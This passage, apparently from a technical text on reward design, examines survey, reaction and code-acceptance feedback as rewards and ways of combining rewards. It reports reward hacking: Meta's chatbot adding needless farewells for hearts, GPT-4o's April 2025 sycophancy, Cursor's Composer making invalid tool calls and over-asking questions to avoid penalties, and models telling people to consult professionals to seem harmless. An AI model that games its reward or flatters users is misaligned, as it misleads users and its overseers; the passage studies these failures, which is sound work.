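The other five rows do not depend on any model's predictions. The survey answers come directly from users, though only from the few who respond. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are the best independent evidence, because the researchers did not use them to train the satisfaction network, and all three improved. Few users press these buttons either, so the test supports a modest improvement but does not show how most users felt.

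### Who answers

People who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that response rates rose with satisfaction. Suppose that 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers of a video receive a survey, and that 3 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 1 per cent of the dissatisfied ones respond. The platform gets 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones, so a video that satisfied half its viewers appears to have satisfied 75 per cent, which is the threshold in the reward.

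The 2025 system gives dissatisfied answers extra weight and then calibrates, but this does not solve the problem, because calibration restores the incorrect proportions found among people who answered.

The usual remedy is *inverse propensity weighting*, which uses a model to predict each person's probability of answering and weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, a satisfied answer gets a weight of 1/0.03, or about 33, and a dissatisfied one gets 1/0.01, or 100. The weights in each group then add up to the correct total of 1,000.

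The model has to predict who will answer from facts that the platform knows about everyone, such as the user's history, the item and the device. It can't use satisfaction, which is unknown for people who don't answer. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look alike in every other respect, the model gives them all the same 2 per cent chance of answering and the bias remains. Very large weights also make training unstable, so the 2020 team limited the weights to the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates, deliberately leaving the correction incomplete.

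In a live test, rankings that used the corrected predictions significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. Such engagement fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often, as expected if the uncorrected model had favored frequent responders over everyone else.

TikTok uses the same remedy. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys in its video feed, which ask whether users liked a video and whether it was appropriate for the platform. Each predicted answer, multiplied by a weight, becomes part of the video's ranking score. *USM* measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "I don't like it" answer above a randomly chosen other answer. Correcting for response bias raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.77 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.86 among the quarter of users least likely to respond. In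 live tests, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5 per cent.

The accuracy figures come only from people who responded, including those in the reluctant quarter, so they don't measure how well the model predicts the views of people who never respond. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random. Weighting makes this problem worse if the random answers come from people who seldom respond, because their answers get the most weight.

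*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap can be in customer-service chats. A model estimated satisfaction from the transcript of every chat, whether or not the customer had rated it. The average was 3.62 for the 537 surveyed sessions and 2.91 for the 8,343 others. The second figure is uncertain because there were few low ratings to check the model against. Recommender systems have no transcripts, and a user who scrolls on leaves much less evidence than one who complains to an agent.

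### Learning from answers as they arrive

A separate satisfaction model can fall behind as users' tastes and the available videos change. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system built for the video company Kuaishou that learns from survey answers and engagement at the same time. EASQ learns to rank videos without using reinforcement learning or planning for later rewards.

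The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears below the video on about 0.5 per cent of views, and users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Fewer than 2 per cent of those views lead to a tap, so the platform gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If the system simply mixed these answers with the engagement data, they would have almost no influence.

EASQ therefore gives them parameters of their own. Let h be the ranking model's internal description of a user and a video, and let a be a small adjustment to it that only survey answers can change. Two parts of the system then receive

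main ranking: h + [a]
satisfaction prediction: [h] + a

The square brackets mark a stopped gradient, so this part uses the value but can't change it. Engagement data trains h, survey answers train a, and both improve the main ranking. Removing the adjustment worsened results more than removing any other component.

A further term in the training pushes the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with. It adapts *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms that do without a reward model. For a preferred video and a less preferred one, the loss is

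L = −log σ(β × [main gap − reference gap])

where each gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two videos' scores, and β is 0.1. In ordinary DPO, the reference gap comes from a frozen copy of the model before training. Li and colleagues take it from the satisfaction part, which keeps learning, so the main ranking gets a stronger push on pairs where it favours the preferred video less than the satisfaction part does. With β at 0.1 the difference is slight. The push is proportional to 0.55 if the main gap falls short by 2 and to 0.45 if it exceeds the reference by 2. Unless the gaps are large, the term therefore acts much like a steady push towards whatever people said they liked.

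In a seven-day test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent on both. These results count actual answers, so they don't rely on one model to evaluate another. EASQ also ranked surveyed videos better than a version of Christakopoulou and colleagues' satisfaction network that Li and colleagues built into their own ranking system. That comparison tests two ways of learning from surveys, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning adds anything.

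The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the survey collects no reasons from people who swipe away immediately.

### Interest, value and the wish to return

Meta has tried several survey questions. Its paper *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, then uses them to train a small model that takes as input the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour.

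Meta previously inferred people's interests by applying rules to their behaviour. When those rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63 per cent. Meta uses the prediction as one input among many, giving videos a modest boost when it is high and demoting them when it is low. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

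Another Meta team compared this question with two others. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked different groups of users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question drew between 58,000 and 77,000 answers in 18 countries. The researchers then added the answers to a model that predicted from behaviour whether someone would come back the next day:

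| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It may not be the best measure of what is good for users, even though it suits a platform that wants them to come back. Within types of content, users' average answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their average answers about whether a video was worth the time, so a system that optimises one will sometimes sacrifice the other. The table also describes real answers, which a working recommender has to predict.

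Bakhshi and colleagues fitted a model to the answers about returning and used its prediction p to adjust each video's ranking score:

- *p above 0.76:* add a fixed boost.
- *p between 0.38 and 0.76:* leave the score alone.
- *p below 0.38:* subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − p.

This is gentler than setting the reward to zero below a threshold. Although the boost is applied in a single jump, the penalty grows from zero, so a small error near 0.38 has little effect. An uncertain prediction leaves the reward unchanged.

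In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. The effects on complaints were clearer, with reported content falling by 1.4 per cent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. The researchers note that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value, and that the survey covers one video at a time, not the whole session. A person could be satisfied with each of 40 videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. On any of these platforms, satisfied answers could also rise because the recommendations have changed users' tastes rather than because the recommendations have improved.

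### Facebook's survey of trust in news outlets

Platforms used survey answers in ranking before anyone used them as a reward for reinforcement learning. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour news from sources that its users said they trusted in a survey. Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018) reprinted the survey's two questions. Facebook asked users whether they recognised certain websites, and then "How much do you trust each of these domains?", with five options from "entirely" to "not at all".

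The answers measured trust in publishers, not in the recommender. Someone can trust a newspaper but distrust the feed that shows its articles, so Facebook could not use the answers to tell whether people's trust in its own choices was well calibrated.

Facebook wanted outlets trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, said Adam Mosseri, who was in charge of the News Feed, so it did not simply average the survey answers. Suppose that 95 per cent of one group of readers and 35 per cent of another trust outlet A, while 60 per cent of each group trust outlet B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average, at 65 per cent, but B is trusted more broadly. A rule that rewards breadth makes it harder for one devoted audience to raise its favourite outlet's ranking. It also gives each audience something close to a veto, since a group that knows how the ranking works can give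 low ratings to an outlet it dislikes.

Coverage was a limitation here too. Mosseri called trust a big signal for publishers on which Facebook had data and "not a signal at all" for the rest. Christakopoulou and colleagues' satisfaction network fills such gaps with predictions. A similar network for news outlets would estimate the public's trust in a publisher that few people had rated, probably from its resemblance to better-known ones. A new outlet could then gain or lose readers because of other outlets' reputations.

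## User reactions as a reward for chatbots

Many chatbots let people react to a reply with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These reactions come from the chatbot's users rather than paid annotators, and companies can collect them without interrupting anyone with a survey. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, used a related reward in 2023. It trained a model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking, and used the model's scores to choose which reply to send.

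Meta trained a chatbot using predicted user reactions as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose which reaction to use, trained a model to predict it and tested the resulting chatbot on Meta AI users.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the last point, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot that day.

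| First-day reaction, 10 percentage points more frequent | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | × 0.93 |

The odds are the chance that someone stays divided by the chance that they leave. If 30 per cent of new users normally stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises the share to 31.6 per cent. That is a small gain for a very large difference in hearts, since only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages get one. The link may also not be causal. Someone who already enjoys talking to chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often. If so, persuading other people to give hearts would not make them stay.

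A designer could try to reward retention directly. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model, because whether a user returns a week later depends little on any single reply.

### Training P[Love]

The reward model, P[Love], has 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, and predicts whether the reply will get a heart. The researchers trained it on a million examples. Only about 1,000 of these would have had hearts at the natural rate, so they raised the share to 10 per cent.

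On later conversations, P[Love] scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen one without 85 per cent of the time. The two replies usually belong to different conversations, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising grateful users rather than good replies. Han and colleagues tested whether such data can teach a model to compare replies to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on the pairs. But unlike Meta's data, that dataset had no missing reactions.

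P[Love] treats every reply without a heart as a 0. As *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a positive reaction requires two things, that the user likes the reply and that they bother to react:

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, if they like it)

Suppose users like 80 per cent of factual answers and 80 per cent of farewells, but give hearts to 1 in 1,000 of the factual answers they like and 2 in 1,000 of the farewells they like. An accurate P[Love] would then score farewells twice as high, although users like both equally often. Recommender systems that learn from surveys face the same problem and correct for it by giving extra weight to responses from people who seldom answer, but P[Love] includes no such correction.

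The same labelling causes P[Love] to penalise correct refusals. People who ask a chatbot for something harmful rarely give it a heart for declining, so almost all correct refusals are labelled 0. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped. They instead kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Before training a chatbot on P[Love], the researchers checked whether P[Love] could predict the results of past live tests. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts it had produced among real users. The correlation was 0.95, which makes P[Love] useful for spotting a new version that users will like less. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to score well on P[Love], so the test does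 not show how accurate the predictions remain once a chatbot is trained to raise its score.

### What happened in the live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the researchers trained it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty. The score combined P[Love] with reward models for helpfulness and safety, both fitted to annotators' judgements. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight of P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

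| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

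Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. Within the researchers' margins of error, the smaller increase could be between 1 and 19 per cent and the larger one between 19 and 37 per cent. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, but one person may send many prompts and give many hearts, so the real margins are probably wider. The larger increase is convincing, but the smaller one could be due to chance.

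P[Love] correctly predicted which version would get the most hearts. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent, more than the hearts did, but the increases need not match because hearts were far more common in the training data than in real conversations. The test does not show whether people were better off in other ways, since hearts were both the training target and the measure of success, and Han and colleagues report no results for thumbs or retention. The live test of the satisfaction reward for recommender systems was stronger in this respect because it also counted dislikes and dismissals.

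Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52 per cent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time. The moderate version therefore lost very little helpfulness by this measure.

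The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people already gave them most often. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

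### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot wished them a good day after almost every message. Both versions trained on P[Love] ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when the chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The good conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the classifier learned only that farewells and hearts occur together. The policy can't improve the earlier conversation when it writes its next reply, but it can raise the classifier's score by adding a farewell.

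The other rewards did not prevent this, perhaps because each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye could raise the P[Love] score on one set without lowering the helpfulness score on another. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the same reply is also helpful.

The extra goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2 per cent more of the aggressive version's replies. If these replies were twice as likely as others to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2 per cent, but it rose by 28 per cent. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. Excessive warmth is harder to identify than a misplaced goodbye. One high-scoring reply to a user who was having a bad day left out the baseline's closing question, "What's on your mind?", and offered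 encouragement and a list of resources instead. Some people would find that more helpful, and others would feel brushed off.

The lower weight reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The researchers saw none in the moderate version because it did not say goodbye repeatedly, but its replies contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

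Excessive warmth became a public problem for OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them at the expense of truth or good judgement. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

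In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

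OpenAI states that it added the thumbs reward, but it is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the thumbs reward had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

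A new reward could have this effect even if the primary reward stayed the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI's account gives no weights or scores, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

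*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later newspaper investigation, was more definite. It reported that teams at OpenAI had examined the update and concluded that it gave too much weight to conversations that users liked. But it also reported that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had been too flattering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in the March version. However, the first explanation describes thumbs as something OpenAI already used to shape its models, without specifying how, so the March version may have learned from them in another way.

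### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, with good results. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people use the product. Since the new reward also came from thumbs ratings, a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well in these tests.

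OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though its public guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it.

Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

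OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the tests on users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes make OpenAI more likely to stop a sycophantic model before release, but they don't remove the incentive that a reward based on thumbs ratings creates during training.

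OpenAI has been less specific about the reward itself. In its first explanation, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. OpenAI was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, and it also took people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But return visits may be a poor safeguard against flattery, because the withdrawn version had done well on that measure.

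OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the guidelines around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The April episode showed that written guidelines have little effect if training rewards something else and no test detects the conflict.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

Some coding tools also learn from live use, and they can observe what people do with the output as well as whether they like it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they turned these choices into a reward without first fitting a reward model.

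In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A designer could get a similar result with a separate model that predicts acceptance and hides weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues believe that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, once did this with a small model based on 11 features. They preferred to train Tab itself to produce fewer bad suggestions.

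Their training method needs data from the current version of the model, so they release a new version and collect users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. More than 400 million requests a day provide plenty of data. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

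Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' responses, turn them into rewards, update the model and test it before release. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

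Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in how the team calculated its rewards. The first involved *tool calls*, the instructions an agent uses to read a file or run a command. The team had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a success, loses 1 point for a failure, and has a 20 per cent chance of success on a hard task. Trying the task earns −0.6 points on average, while making an invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until the team started counting those calls as failures.

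The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad edits by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. The team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught with real users than in a simulation because people trying to get work done will complain. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is more plausible for code than for conversation. A programmer has to deal with edits that don't work, so an edit's survival in the code is some evidence of quality, while someone who enjoys a flattering reply may never discover that it was wrong. Even for code,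 acceptance measures how much programmers rely on the tool, and those who trust it too much will accept mistakes.

Programmers also correct the tool's suggestions, and a correction contains more information than a rejection because it shows what the tool should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used such corrections, without a reward, to train a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. The system records the code on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes the code now between those two pieces as the correct answer, and a language model trims this to a suitable length. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The method depends on people finishing the work themselves when the model gets it wrong, which programmers do routinely, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice rarely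 writes out the answer it should have given.

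## Combining a learned human reward with other objectives

A reward that predicts people's approval leaves out much of what designers want, so they usually combine it with other rewards. Meta trained its chatbot with three, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several. Training still requires a single number for each reply, and the rule for combining the rewards into that number can change which reply scores highest.

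Suppose someone with toothache asks a chatbot how many painkillers they can take. Answer A gives complete instructions but suggests a dose above the safe limit. Answer B gives the safe dose and warns against exceeding it. Answer C is sympathetic and tells the person to ask a pharmacist, but gives no dose. Three reward models score the answers from 0 to 1:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
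| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### Five ways to combine scores

With w₁, w₂ and w₃ as weights, a *weighted sum* is

w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × approval

A *product* multiplies the scores, so one very low score makes the combined reward low. A *gate* counts some rewards only if another passes a threshold, like the satisfaction threshold in the reward for recommender systems. In the table below, the weighted sum counts only if safety is at least 0.5. A *constraint* sets a limit on one objective while the agent maximises another. Here the agent maximises average helpfulness while keeping average safety at 0.6 or more. With *separate prompts*, each reward model scores only the replies to its own set of questions.

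| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | C |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 | A |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 | B |
| Gate, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.65 | B |
| Constraint | – | – | – | A and B, half the time each |
| Separate prompts | – | – | – | A on helpfulness prompts, C on safety and approval prompts |

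Designers usually enforce a constraint with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is a weight that changes during training. The agent maximises

helpfulness + λ × (safety − 0.6)

and λ rises while average safety is below 0.6 and falls while it is above. At λ = 0.5, A and B both score 0.8 and C scores 0.55. Giving A and B half the time each then meets the limit exactly, with an average helpfulness of 0.8. Always giving B would be safer, but helpfulness would be only 0.7. The best policy therefore gives the dangerous answer half the time, because the limit applies to the average and not to each reply.

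Giving each reward model its own set of prompts avoids adding up different scores for one reply. Han and colleagues did this for Meta's chatbot and found it important that each set resembled the questions its model was trained on. However, replies to the helpfulness prompts get no safety score, so if the question about painkillers were among them, training would favour answer A.

### What a weight means

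A learned reward has no natural unit, so a weight has no fixed meaning. In the example, doubling every helpfulness score changes the winner under equal weights from C to A, even though the answers' ranking by helpfulness stays the same.

With a product, by contrast, doubling the scores does not change the winner, but adding a constant can. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, yet it gives C the highest product instead of B. A gate is sensitive to both changes unless the designer adjusts the threshold to match.

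One remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of replies to each prompt and standardises their total rewards within the group. *GDPO* (2026) describes how this loses information. Suppose a group contains two replies, one earning a point from each of two rewards and the other earning nothing. Their totals of 2 and 0 standardise to the same values as totals of 1 and 0, so satisfying both rewards counts no more than satisfying one. GDPO preserves the difference by standardising each reward separately before adding them.

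The effect of a weight also depends on whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are weighted and added. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to reach a goal and avoid lava. When the researchers added the rewards before standardising, a weight of just 0.01 on the lava penalty made the agent avoid lava almost completely. A likely reason is that standardising can enlarge small differences. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, standardising gives the same values as for 1, 1, 1 and 0. When the researchers standardised before applying the weights, raising the weight reduced contact with lava more gradually.

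Standardising each reward separately can still magnify trivial differences. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct solutions to a maths problem, one of which scores 0.01 lower on a reward for brevity. After standardising, that solution gets −2.47 points. In another group, with four correct and four wrong solutions, each wrong one gets −1.87. The correct but slightly longer solution therefore receives a larger penalty than a wrong one.

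### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Changing the weights moves training along the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies for which no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Guo and colleagues described the choice between human trust and task reward this way, but noted that computing the frontier can take a lot of work and that choosing a point on it requires expert knowledge. This is one reason they used a trust term with a limited loss instead.

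A weighted sum can't reach every point on the frontier. Suppose a designer has three versions of a chatbot:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the bold version scores 10w, the cautious one 10(1 − w) and the balanced one 4. Whatever w is, either the bold or the cautious version scores at least 5, so the balanced one never scores highest. The same happens on any concave part of the frontier, where it bends inwards.

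Mixing policies avoids this problem only on average. A chatbot that switches at random between bold and cautious averages 5 on both measures, which beats the balanced version, but half of its users get unsafe answers and the other half get useless ones. A designer who wants every answer to be acceptable on both measures needs a rule that penalises imbalance within each answer. Multiplying the two scores does this, giving the balanced version 16 and the bold and cautious versions 0.

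### A sum that behaves like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to get a similar effect from a sum. They transform each score r into

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt, one that the designer considers good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the new reply to the reference. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant in the scores.

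The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(u/β)

With β at 1, e^u is the probability that the reply beats the reference, so training favours replies in proportion to their chance of being good. Adding the transformed scores for two qualities multiplies these probabilities, which gives the chance that the reply is good in both respects, provided that people judge the two qualities independently. An annotator who marks a reply down on everything because of its tone would break this assumption.

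Suppose one reply has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Each reply's raw scores add to 4.4, so an ordinary sum treats the replies as equal. The transformed scores correspond to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.45, so training favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve replies that are already good. If one reply has a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99 per cent chance, training on the raw score favours the better one by a factor of 10, while training on the transformed score favours it by a factor of 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such replies apart, so a factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

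They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and compared it with the best of nine weighted sums. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used to train the policy, rated it both more helpful and more harmless than the original policy's typical reply. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the original policy. The weighted sum's results also got worse once the policy had moved far enough, a sign that it was exploiting the reward models. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors.

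In tests with one reward at a time, models trained on raw scores often took shortcuts, either formatting answers as lists to seem helpful or telling people to consult a professional to seem harmless. Models trained on transformed scores did this less.

The designer still has to choose the references. When Wang and colleagues set r_ref to 0 for every prompt, they got worse results than with raw scores. Setting a lower reference for helpfulness makes that goal easier to satisfy, so training focuses more on harmlessness. The references therefore play the same role as weights, but they are easier to discuss because they specify how good a reply needs to be.

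### Stopping a reward at its useful limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to keep each reward from rising past the point where it stops predicting quality. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the real one, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety.

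Training on either reward alone raised this average at first and then lowered it. They call the reward's value at the peak its *proxy point*. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of values for the two together differed from their separate proxy points.

They then tried several ways to use the proxy points as limits. In the most successful version, the main objective was to stay close to the original model, and each reward had to match its proxy point exactly. The Lagrange multipliers could become negative, so the policy lost reward for exceeding a proxy point. A version that only required each reward to reach its proxy point did slightly worse by the end, perhaps because one reward kept rising. Both versions beat a weighted sum they had tuned over ten runs. The exact version also remained more stable than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as long.

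Moving the targets up or down by 10 per cent made the results worse, so the method depends on finding them accurately. Finding them requires some access to the true objective, which in practice means repeated human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues made the search more efficient by adjusting the targets during a single training run, but it still requires evaluating the true objective during that run.

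Neither of their rewards was a model of people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model. The researchers had to change how they bounded the multiplier because it stayed high for too long after the policy met its limit.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used a constraint to limit harm. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

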